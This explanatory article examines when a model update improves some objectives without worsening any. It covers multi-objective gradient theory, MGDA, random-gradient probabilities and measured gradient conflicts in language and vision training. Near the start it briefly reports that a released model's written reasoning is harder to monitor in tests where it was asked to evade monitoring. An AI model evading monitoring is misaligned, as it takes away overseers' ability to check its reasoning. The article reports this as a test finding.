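# How often a Pareto-improving model update exists in practice

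## What a Pareto-improving update is, and what "how often" can mean

A model update is any change to a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. An update can be as small as a single training step or as large as the move from one released version to the next. It is Pareto-improving if it improves results for at least one objective or group of people and worsens them for none. The term comes from welfare economics and is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923).

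Whenever a training run ends, developers have the old weights and a new set, and they want to know whether switching will make anyone worse off. Good test results are not enough to rule that out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, has 38 rows of test results with scores for both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra is ahead in all of them. But the announcement also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the model was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. For anyone who cares about monitoring, the new model is worse in that respect.

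A later release in November 2026 raised a similar doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces one at a time). But Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers ran into unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those reviewers were judging slightly different weights from the ones users received.

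An objective is anything that someone scores separately before and after an update, such as a task, a benchmark, a safety measure, or the satisfaction of a group of users. Losses on anything that nobody scores go undetected.

### How training changes the weights

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones on some set of examples. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A small enough step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. When a developer trains on several tasks at once, each with its own loss L₁, L₂, …, one step looks like this:

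θ_new = θ_old − η (p₁∇L₁ + p₂∇L₂ + … )

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L₁ for the gradient of the first loss and η for the step size. The numbers p₁, p₂, … set the importance of each task and add up to one. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) point out in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* that most methods for training on several tasks fit this form and differ in how they choose the p's. Scalarization keeps them constant, which amounts to training on a weighted average of the losses. A step can therefore lower the average while raising one of the losses.

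*Fine-tuning* means further training a model that has already been trained, usually on narrower data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the data are prompts paired with example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer.

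Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a large weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices B and A and uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W.

### Pareto improvement, tolerance and the Pareto front

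Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, define a Pareto improvement for models. Let U(g) be how well a model serves group g. A new model is a *weak* Pareto improvement over a baseline model if U_new(g) ≥ U_base(g) for every group and U_new(g) > U_base(g) for at least one. It is a *strict* Pareto improvement if U_new(g) > U_base(g) for every group. Without an adjective, "Pareto improvement" means the weak version.

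Take an invented model with three objectives and three candidate updates.

| | Coding | Medical questions | Refusing harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70.0 |
| Update A | 63 | 72 | 81 | 72.0 |
| Update B | 66 | 70 | 80 | 72.0 |
| Update C | 72 | 69.6 | 83 | 74.9 |

Update A is a strict Pareto improvement and update B is a weak one. Update C has by far the best average, but it is not a Pareto improvement because its score on medical questions drops by 0.4 points.

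Many developers would accept update C anyway, and a definition can allow for this by including a *tolerance*, the largest loss on an objective that still counts as no loss. At a tolerance of half a point, C is a Pareto improvement. Zhao and colleagues report a real case with a smaller loss. They built a training method to help users with uncommon preferences, whom reward models tend to serve badly. On a benchmark called DSP, their method raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting minority preferences from 31.47% under standard training to 74.47%, while accuracy for the majority fell from 78.76% to 78.72%. This is not a Pareto improvement by the exact definition, but it would be odd to refuse a gain of 43 points because of a loss of 0.04 points. On their other benchmark, Personal-LLM, both groups gained, so no tolerance is needed.

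Losses within a tolerance can add up over successive updates. If a developer allows a one-point loss per update and measures each update against the one before, ten updates can lower the same objective by ten points without breaking the rule. Measuring every update against the same earlier version avoids this.

The *Pareto front* is the set of models that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If the four models in the table were the only possible ones, A, B and C would all be on the front, since each beats the other two on at least one objective, and the current model would be behind it. A model has a Pareto-improving update available exactly when it is behind the front. Developers never see the whole set of possible models, so they seldom know how far behind the front their model is.

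### Whether an update exists, whether training finds it, whether tests can confirm it

"How often can everyone gain?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether any Pareto-improving update *exists* from the present weights. A single example proves that one does, but it is much harder to prove that none does, because that claim covers every set of weights the model could take. Failed attempts alone cannot prove it, so it requires mathematics, or at least a close look at how the losses behave around the present weights.

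Whether ordinary training *finds* such an update depends on the methods and data, and the evidence comes from training runs. In a typical run from *Piccolo* (2026), more training on a fixed pool of data, up to a million sample exposures, raised the model's score on one family of tests by 0.60 points and lowered its scores on two others by 1.29 and 1.69. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a far larger loss. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, with full fine-tuning, improved a 14-billion-parameter model on the kind of problem it trained on but cut its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 0.458 to 0.222 when the model reasoned at length before answering.

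Neither run rules out a better update. Changing the training data can be enough to reach one, or at least come closer. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) measured how supervised fine-tuning on a new task, jigsaw puzzles made from images, affected models' existing ability to locate things in pictures. Training on one set of worked solutions improved the new skill at the expense of the old one, but the trade-off was clearly better with another set, made of text to which the starting model already assigned a higher probability.

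Even if training has found a Pareto-improving update, *confirmation* depends on test scores, which can change for reasons unrelated to the weights. In the *Piccolo* experiments, changing the layout of the input while leaving the weights untouched raised one score by 1.14 points and lowered another by 3.00. A careless comparison of two models could mistake that for the effect of an update. Scores also vary by chance. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared merging the weights of specialist models with training a single model on all the tasks together. On AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps, differences of one or two tasks were too small to distinguish from noise. A developer who applies a rule against any loss has to judge differences that small.

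The sections that follow take existence first, then what training finds, then confirmation.

### Better than the old model, or better than a specialist

Whether an updated model performs worse on an objective depends on the baseline. The *previous-model baseline* is the model before the update. The *specialist baseline* is a separate model trained for that objective alone.

Research on *negative transfer*, a loss on one task caused by training on another, often uses the specialist baseline. Royer and colleagues, for instance, compared each jointly trained model with a model of the same size trained on a single dataset, and they tuned the training settings for the single-dataset model. This comparison is sensible for an engineer choosing between one shared model and several separate ones. The previous-model baseline is more natural in lifelong learning, where data arrive in a stream and new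 training may overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from multi-task learning, where the data for all the tasks are available from the start.

The same model can be a Pareto improvement over one baseline but not the other. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) fine-tuned open models for customer support at the company Dialpad. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, on four in-house tasks. Classification tasks are scored by exact matches, and writing tasks by word overlap with a reference text.

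| Task | Before | Specialist | Joint model | Joint against specialist | Joint against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing action items | 40.0 | 64.6 | 63.7 | −0.9 | +23.7 |
| Classifying a call's outcome | 39.4 | 85.7 | 79.7 | −6.0 | +40.3 |
| Summarizing meetings | 47.7 | 67.1 | 66.7 | −0.4 | +19.0 |
| Classifying a call's purpose | 40.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | −0.5 | +17.0 |

The joint model does worse than the specialists on all four tasks, though the half-point difference in identifying a call's purpose is only one call out of 200. It is a strict Pareto improvement, by a wide margin, over the model that Dialpad started from. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside customer support, in models that extract shared and contradictory statements from texts. Joint fine-tuning on four tasks substantially improved on the same model without fine-tuning, but performed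 somewhat worse than separate fine-tuning for each task.

Conversely, a joint model can match a specialist and still be worse than the original model. On a public question-answering test, the larger Qwen3-8B scored 49.0 before any fine-tuning, 39.6 as a specialist and 39.8 as a joint model. Joint training looks slightly better than specializing, but users of the original model would have lost more than nine points. A specialist is therefore a poor baseline when specializing itself lowers the score. The training data is the likely reason for the drop, since it had only 200 examples, all simulated, while experts had written the test questions.

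The previous model is the right baseline for judging whether an update makes anyone worse off. Users compare a new model with the one they had, and seldom with a specialist model that nobody offered them. Reports of negative transfer are still useful, mainly for showing how much the joint model could improve, but counting them doesn't tell us how many people or tasks an update made worse off.

### Smaller groups make the condition harder to meet

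A developer can score mathematics as one objective or split it by topic, by difficulty, or by whether the model reasons at length before answering. The training run in *What Broke & Why* improved the model's performance on the mathematics it was trained on but roughly halved its AIME score. A single score for mathematics might have shown a gain, a loss or no change, depending on the mix of questions.

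The direction of the effect is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a large group consists of smaller groups with fixed shares w₁, w₂, …, none of them negative, and that its score is the weighted average of theirs. If an update changes the small groups' scores by d₁, d₂, …, it changes the large group's score by

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

If none of the d's is negative, D cannot be negative, so an update that harms none of the small groups harms no large group made from them. The same holds with a tolerance of t points. If no small group loses more than t points, neither does the large group.

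An update can raise the overall score and still harm some users. Suppose 90% of users gain 2 points and 10% lose 10. The overall score rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points, so a developer who looks only at the total sees an improvement. Every update that passes the fine test also passes the coarse one, but not the reverse. As the groups get smaller, the share of updates that harm no group can therefore fall but cannot rise.

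A Pareto-improving update is sure to raise the overall score only if each group's share of users stays fixed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for one group and 50% for another, and the first group makes up 80% of users. The overall score is 82%. If an update raises both groups' scores by one percentage point while the second group grows to half of all users, the overall score drops to 71%, although the update harmed neither group. Comparisons between two released versions have this problem whenever the users or the test questions change along with the model.

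In the finest grouping, each group is a single test question or a single person. One negative flip (a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong) is then enough to disqualify an update. One dissatisfied user is also enough under a unanimity rule, which accepts an update only if no objective, group or person is worse off.

### What a frequency has to specify

A percentage of Pareto-improving updates is meaningful only if the population of updates, the objectives, the baseline and the tolerance are specified. In Laskar and colleagues' customer-support experiments, the answer varies widely with these choices. Their main results cover seven models, each with full joint fine-tuning on four in-house tasks and, separately, on four public ones. Compared with the starting model, with no tolerance, the update was a Pareto improvement for all seven models on the in-house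 tasks but for only one on the public tasks, where question answering was the only task that got worse. Compared with specialists, the in-house count drops from seven to zero, or to one with a tolerance of half a point.

*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) specifies the updates, objectives, baseline and threshold for harm. Each update is a LoRA fine-tuning of one of nine open models on one benchmark in one language. The objectives are the 44 combinations of four benchmarks and eleven languages. The baseline is the starting model, and harm means a loss of at least one percentage point. Excluding the combination used for training, scores rose in 59.7% of cases. The harm rate was 7.1% for the same benchmark in another language, 11.4% for another benchmark in the same language, and 9.5% when both differed.

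Those rates are shares of objectives, so the share of updates that harmed at least one objective can be much higher. Each update could affect 43 other combinations: ten in the first category, three in the second and thirty in the third. At the reported rates, the average update harmed about four of them. Unless the losses were concentrated in a minority of runs, updates that harmed none of the 43 must have been uncommon, even though more than nine in ten individual comparisons showed no harm.

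## When one small change can help every objective

For very small updates, the question of existence has an exact answer, because the gradients alone determine which losses rise and which fall. Write g₁, g₂, …, g_K for the gradients of K losses at the present weights. If a developer moves the weights from θ to θ + ηd, where d is some direction and η is small, loss number i changes by approximately

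η (gᵢ · d).

The dot stands for the *inner product*, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. It is positive when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. A *common descent direction* is a d that makes all K inner products negative, so a small enough step along it lowers every loss.

### The exact condition

A common descent direction exists unless some numbers p₁, p₂, …, p_K, none of them negative and adding up to one, satisfy

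p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_K g_K = 0.

In other words, some weighted average of the gradients must be zero. The term *Pareto stationary point* describes a model where this is true. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) brought the term from the mathematics of optimization into neural network training.

For one half of the proof, suppose the equation holds. Taking the inner product of both sides with any direction d gives p₁(g₁·d) + p₂(g₂·d) + … = 0. A weighted average of negative numbers is negative, so the inner products can't all be negative, and d is not a common descent direction.

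The condition also has a geometric form. If each gradient is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the weighted averages of the gradients fill the *convex hull* of the arrows' tips, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A common descent direction exists when the hull does not contain the origin. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) gives an equivalent test, which is whether all the arrows lie in one half-space, meaning strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin.

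With two objectives, some small change helps both unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. This holds even when the gradients are 179 degrees apart. With three or more objectives, checking each pair is not enough. Three gradients of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so no direction improves all three to first order, even though no two of them are opposed.

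A Pareto stationary point doesn't rule out every improvement. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that directions that lower only some of the losses may remain, and a step that does this while leaving the other losses unchanged is a weak Pareto improvement. Larger moves may also help. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but Sener and Koltun point out that the reverse may not hold, so a stationary model can still be far from the front.

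### The shortest average gradient

The other half of the proof constructs a common descent direction. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, built a training method on it. Let v be the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients, and take any single gradient gᵢ. Every point on the straight line from v to gᵢ is itself a weighted average, so none of these points can be shorter than v. For every t between 0 and 1,

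|v + t(gᵢ − v)|² ≥ |v|².

Multiplying out and subtracting |v|² from both sides leaves 2t v·(gᵢ − v) + t²|gᵢ − v|² ≥ 0. Divide by t, let t shrink to zero, and the second term disappears. What remains is v·(gᵢ − v) ≥ 0, or

gᵢ · v ≥ |v|².

The inner product of v with every gradient is therefore at least |v|², the squared length of v. Unless v is zero, a small step in the direction −v lowers every loss. For gradients with positive weight in the average, the inner product is exactly |v|², so those losses all fall at the same rate.

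Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, derive the same vector in a different way. They look for the step that maximizes the smallest gain among the objectives, with a penalty on long steps, and the solution is −v.

How long may the step be? Suppose that no gradient changes by more than L times the distance moved. This *smoothness constant* L (without a subscript, unlike the losses L₁, L₂, …) limits how quickly the slopes can turn against the step. A step from θ to θ − ηv then satisfies

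change in loss i ≤ −η (gᵢ·v) + ½Lη²|v|² ≤ −η (1 − ½Lη) |v|².

The right-hand side is negative for every η between 0 and 2/L, so any step size in that range lowers every loss. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/L, where each loss falls by at least |v|²/2L. A developer who doesn't know L can start with a large step and keep halving it until every loss has dropped by enough, as Fliege and colleagues do in their algorithm.

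Désidéri proved that repeating such steps leads toward a Pareto stationary point. Fliege and colleagues showed that, if at least one loss has a lower limit, the shortest v found in the first k steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, the same rate as for gradient descent on a single loss.

### Three worked examples

Suppose a model has two weights and two losses, with gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1). The average gradient is (4.5, 0.5), and its inner product with the second gradient is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so a small step against the average raises the second loss. *Gradient conflict* means a negative inner product like this one, either between two objectives' gradients or between one objective's gradient and the combined gradient.

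There is still a direction that improves both objectives. For two gradients, Sener and Koltun give the weight of the first in v as (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|², limited to the range 0 to 1. Here the weight is 12/122, or about 9.8%, and v is roughly (0.08, 0.90). The table shows how fast each loss changes per unit of distance for steps against five different vectors.

| Step against | First loss | Second loss |
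|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −10.00 | +1.00 |
| Second gradient | +7.07 | −1.41 |
| Their average | −9.94 | +0.88 |
| MGDA's vector v | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Average after scaling both gradients to length one | −3.83 | −0.54 |

Ordinary scalarization could also have produced a joint improvement, but only if the developer had given the first loss between 1/11 and 1/6 of the total weight. An equal split is well outside that range. So when training on an average harms one objective, the weighting may be the cause, and the objectives aren't necessarily incompatible.

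MGDA also favors the second loss, which falls at 64% of its best possible rate, while the first falls at only 9%. Nakamura, Grassi and Wolf (2022), in *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning*, describe this tendency to favor the objective with the smallest gradient. One remedy is to scale every gradient to length one before averaging, as in the last row of the table, where both losses fall at 38% of their best rates.

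In the second example, two gradients of length one point 170 degrees apart. Their shortest weighted average lies halfway between them and has length cos 85°, or about 0.09. A common descent direction exists because the gradients are not exactly opposite, but the guaranteed gain depends on the squared length, which is 0.0076. Even with the best step size, the guaranteed decrease in each loss is less than 1% of what a step along its own gradient would guarantee.

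For the third, suppose K gradients have length one and are all at right angles to one another, so no pair conflicts. Their shortest weighted average gives each gradient a weight of 1/K and has a squared length of 1/K, so each objective is guaranteed 1/K of the gain its own gradient would give. Across all K objectives, these guaranteed gains add up to the gain from training one objective alone.

When there are many objectives, even slight conflict between them can make joint improvement impossible. If every pair of unit gradients from K objectives has the same inner product c, the squared length of their average is (1 + (K − 1)c)/K, which reaches zero at c = −1/(K − 1). Two objectives must be exactly opposed before joint improvement becomes impossible, but for 101 objectives an inner product of −0.01 between every pair is enough, which corresponds to angles of about 90.6 degrees.

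### Random gradients in a large space

How often should one expect the gradients to share a half-space? If their directions were random, a theorem that James Wendel published in 1962 would give the answer. For N random directions in d dimensions, with N greater than d, the probability is

P = (1/2^(N−1)) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If N is at most d, the probability is 1.

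The formula comes from counting regions. For each loss, the directions that leave it unchanged form a flat surface through the origin, and N such surfaces cut the space into regions. All directions within a region raise the same losses and lower the same losses. In a plane, for example, three lines through the origin make six regions, so only six of the 2³ = 8 combinations of rising and falling losses occur. If each gradient is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, each combination is equally likely to be among those six, so the probability that some direction lowers all three losses is P = 6/8.

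Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) give the exact conditions in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*. Reversing any of the vectors must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged, and any d of them must be linearly independent with probability 1 (none of the d is a linear combination of the others). The vectors need not be statistically independent.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) rewrites the formula in a more memorable form. P is the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N = 2d, this is the probability that fewer than half the tosses are heads, which is exactly one half. For 20 objectives, P depends on the number of dimensions as follows.

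| Dimensions | Probability that 20 random gradients share a half-space |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 8 | 18% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 12 | 82% |
| 15 | 99% |
| 20 or more | 100% |

When the number of dimensions d is large, the probability that one small change can help every objective drops abruptly as the number of objectives N grows. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) places the drop in a narrow window around N/d = 2, whose width shrinks like 1/√d. With 1,000 dimensions, the probability is about 99% for 1,900 objectives and between 1% and 2% for 2,100.

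Each weight is one dimension, so by this reckoning a model with four billion weights would be certain to have a common descent direction for up to four billion objectives. It would have a 50% chance of having one for eight billion, roughly one objective for every living person. Even a rank-16 LoRA addition to a single large matrix has about 3,000 times as many adjustable numbers as Dymkiewicz and colleagues had objectives.

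When there are fewer objectives than dimensions and the gradients are linearly independent, the equations gᵢ·d = −1 have a solution d, which is a common descent direction whether or not the gradients are random. A shared tendency among random gradients doesn't make a common descent direction less likely than it is in the balanced case that Wendel's formula describes. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a result by Wagner and Welzl that vectors drawn independently from one distribution with a density are least likely to share a half-space when that distribution is balanced.

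By this argument, small joint improvements should nearly always exist. But real gradients come from an already trained model and a chosen set of objectives.

### Training uses up the directions that help everyone

If scalarization converges fully, the gradient of its weighted average is zero, which is the condition for a Pareto stationary point with the same coefficients p. A fully converged model therefore has no common descent direction for its training losses, however many parameters it has. The gradients of those losses are no longer linearly independent, because their weighted sum is zero.

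Adding a new objective to such a model doesn't restore a strict joint improvement, since the old gradients still cancel. But with billions of dimensions and few old objectives, there is normally a direction at right angles to all the old gradients along which the new loss falls. A small step of size η in that direction lowers the new loss in proportion to η and raises the old losses by at most an amount proportional to η². A rule that forbids any increase in the old losses may therefore exclude every such step, but even a tiny tolerance allows those that are small enough.

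It is less clear whether real training gets that far. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the length of the gradient in several training runs. With good optimizers, it decreased on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, as theory predicts. It hardly decreased for GPT-2 and grew on the larger image dataset ImageNet, although the optimizers were still making consistent progress.

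A gradient's length is a poor gauge of how much room for improvement remains. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) studied a language model with 120 million weights whose gradient more than doubled in length toward the end of training. He traced the growth to an interaction between the learning-rate schedule, layers that rescale the model's internal signals, and *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights. Correcting the weight decay removed most of the growth and also lowered the loss.

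The continuing progress is better evidence, since a loss that is still falling steadily has not reached a minimum. But it shows only that one average of the losses can still fall, and some other weighted average of the same gradients might already be zero. Exact stationarity still seems unlikely in large language models, but it seems quite possible that v is short, meaning that a common descent direction exists but offers little gain.

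### Opposed objectives and few dimensions

Some objectives conflict by construction. Suppose two groups want opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, and the model answers "yes" with probability q and "no" with probability 1 − q. The usual losses are −log q for the first group and −log(1 − q) for the second. Their gradients, −∇q/q and ∇q/(1 − q), point in opposite directions and cancel when weighted by q and 1 − q. Adding parameters to the model can't remove the conflict, because both losses depend on the model only through q.

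Most pairs of objectives are less opposed, and many have much in common, so only measurements of real gradients can show how often they conflict. Wendel's formula doesn't give that rate because it assumes that each gradient is as likely to point in a given direction as in the opposite one, and developers don't choose objectives to satisfy that assumption.

The relevant number of dimensions may also be much smaller than the number of weights. If an update can only move the model within a few dimensions, only the parts of the gradients that lie in those dimensions matter. For 20 random gradients, limiting updates to 5 dimensions reduces the chance of a joint improvement from certainty to 1%. Sharp curvature in the losses can have this effect without an explicit restriction, because even a short step in a sharply curved direction overshoots, and the tiny steps that remain possible add little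 in practice.

### How far a joint improvement lasts

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measured how far a model can move along an update made for one loss before another loss rises. They double or halve a trial step until it crosses that point, then repeatedly split the remaining interval to locate it more precisely. This takes about five or six evaluations of the loss, so it works on large models.

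The test case was OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, updated on mixtures of mathematics and the general web text from its original training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times as sensitive as the losses on other tasks, so a step about a tenth as long was enough to raise it. Adding more web text lengthened the safe step for most tasks. When the mixture was almost all web text, mathematics and general knowledge limited the step instead. At around 70% web text, the limits for the different tasks roughly coincided, which allowed the longest step before the loss on any task rose.

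The researchers then trained the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and step sizes. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were typically highest outside the safe range, where scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell. Joint improvement was still possible, and the best compromise for improving mathematics while maintaining MMLU was around 60% web text with a moderate step size.

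The bound of 2/L is cautious, because L allows for the sharpest curvature in any direction, and a particular step usually meets less. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steps could be up to 20 times as long as the corresponding threshold before the loss began to rise. However, developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step separately for each weight, and the guarantee for v doesn't hold under arbitrary rescaling. In the first worked example, making the first coordinate of MGDA's step 20 times as large makes the second objective worse instead of better.

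### Sampled gradients and benchmark scores

Developers usually estimate a gradient from a small batch of their data, and Defazio notes that in language-model training most of the length of such an estimate comes from noise. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) reports that common directions computed from samples are biased, so even their average over many batches differs from the true v. This is partly because the share given to each objective's gradient is computed from the same noisy gradients that are then combined.

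The noise can even make a common descent direction appear where none exists. Suppose the true gradients are g and −g, as for the two groups with opposite wishes, and each batch adds some independent noise. With billions of weights, the two estimates will almost never point in exactly opposite directions, so MGDA returns a direction that lowers both losses on the sampled examples. On the full data, to a first approximation, that step raises one loss by as much as it lowers the other. This mistake is easier to make when a model has many weights, so a developer has to check the direction on examples that weren't used to choose it.

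Finally, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher benchmark score. Benchmarks usually count correct answers, and a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 31% gets no credit if a wrong answer still has 50%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and an update raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% on the first and lowers it from 51% to 49% on the second, which has only two options. The average loss falls from 1.83 to 1.16, but the number of correct answers drops from one to zero.

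## How often objectives conflict during training, and what larger models change

If gradients pointed in random directions, a model with billions of weights would nearly always have some small change that helped every objective. Real gradients aren't random, so researchers have measured the angles between them during training. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and a negative value is called a gradient conflict.

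### Language data and vision tasks

In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the cosines between gradients while training two language models from scratch. They trained a model with one billion weights on web text in English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic, and one with 750 million weights on English text from six domains. The cosine seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between domains. In both models it started high and declined during training. Related languages such as English and German had closely aligned gradients, while the English domains were all aligned to a similar degree.

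These figures leave plenty of room for joint improvement. If the cosine between every pair of the six gradients were −0.1 and each gradient were scaled to length one, the inner product of each gradient with the sum of all six would be 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a small step against the sum would lower all six losses. Without the rescaling, if five gradients were equally long and the sixth were longer, the same step would raise a loss only if the sixth were more than six times as long as each of the others. Li and colleagues also tried PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before the step. It did about as well as ordinary training on a mixture, because there was rarely anything to remove.

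Conflict is much more common in vision. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, trained image models on several tasks at once, such as labeling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. They computed the cosine for each pair of tasks at every training step.

| Dataset | Cosine below 0 | Cosine below −0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| CityScapes | 40% | 11% |
| NYUv2 | 38% | 24% |
| PASCAL-Context | 39% | 11% |

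Li and colleagues describe conflict as common in vision models and small language models but rare in large language models. Size is probably not the main reason for the difference. When Royer and colleagues varied the size of their vision models, the share of conflicting pairs hardly changed. On Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images labeled for many tasks, changing the learning rate produced more than 25 times as much variance in that share as changing the model's width.

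A more likely reason is that all of Li and colleagues' datasets use the same task, predicting the next token, whereas the vision models had to produce different kinds of output. Batch size may also matter. Shi and colleagues used batches of two to eight images on these datasets, and two tasks can conflict on a few images without conflicting on the whole dataset.

### Why counting conflicts predicts little

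CityScapes has only two tasks, so at the steps Shi and colleagues counted as conflicts, some small change to the model would still have helped both tasks unless their gradients were exactly opposed.

Under ordinary training, too, gradients can conflict without making either objective worse. When the cosine of the angle φ between g₁ and g₂ is negative, a small step against g₁ + g₂ raises the first loss only if g₂ is more than 1/|cos φ| times as long as g₁. At a cosine of −0.08, one gradient would have to be more than 12.5 times as long as the other. Nearly nine in ten of the CityScapes measurements were above −0.08, where a loss can rise only if the imbalance is even greater, and can't rise at all if the cosine is zero or positive.

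Royer and colleagues compared conflict rates with model performance on a task of recognizing 40 attributes in celebrity photos. Models with very high conflict rates performed poorly, as in early training. At lower rates, conflict had little to do with performance, and it often became more frequent late in training while the loss was still falling steadily. Differences between datasets were more informative. Among the six image domains of the DomainNet benchmark, quick doodles stood out both for their conflicts with the other domains and for their results in joint training.

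Removing conflicts does not always improve results. Shi and colleagues' method gives each task a separate copy of the layers where conflict is most frequent. On CityScapes, this cut the number of cosines below −0.02 by 79%, while methods that only adjust the gradients cut it by at most 22%. But on a benchmark of overlapping digits and clothes, the method gave worse results when it counted every negative cosine as a conflict than when it counted only the more strongly negative ones. They suggest that some mildly conflicting gradients help the model learn structure that the tasks share.

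It also matters whether the objectives use the same examples. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict properties of molecules and checked whether the cosines matched the correlations between the properties themselves. The match was close (r = 0.94) on a dataset of drug side effects where every molecule had a label for every property. They then split the molecules so that the tasks shared fewer of them. The match remained strong above 40% overlap, but below 30% they couldn't distinguish it from noise.

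Zhang and Cheng conclude that gradients from separate samples carry no information about how tasks are related. If that holds for text, the cosines between languages are weak evidence of whether the languages are compatible, since each language has its own documents. The inner product of the full gradients still shows whether a small step lowers both losses, regardless of how many samples the tasks share. But when they share few, it is harder to know why two gradients disagree, and so whether better-matched data would help.

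Their results also suggest that the cosine threshold for predicting a gain from joint training should be above zero. Pairs of properties with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average from joint training compared with specialists, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

### Conflict after pretraining

Li and colleagues' figures may well not carry over to fine-tuning. Early in pretraining, a model learns things that help with almost any text, so the gradients from different texts point in similar directions. Fine-tuning starts where their curves end, after the model has already learned much of this. It also often uses only the new data, so the batches contain no examples that would correct the model when an old skill starts to get worse.

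In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA weights for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another, using four datasets and both orders. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the preferred one, without a separate reward model. During the second stage, they measured the cosine between the new objective's gradient and the old one's.

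The table gives the mean cosine and the change in each objective over the second stage. The score is the percentage of held-out pairs on which the model favors the preferred answer more strongly than the original Llama model did.

| Dataset and order | Mean cosine | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.004 | −5.6 | +19.7 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | −0.007 | −10.7 | +18.6 |
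| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 0.000 | −6.0 | +8.6 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | −0.002 | −9.0 | +38.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.003 | +0.3 | +7.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | +0.028 | −9.9 | +21.9 |
| UltraFeedback: following instructions, then honesty | +0.004 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then following instructions | −0.001 | +1.7 | +2.1 |

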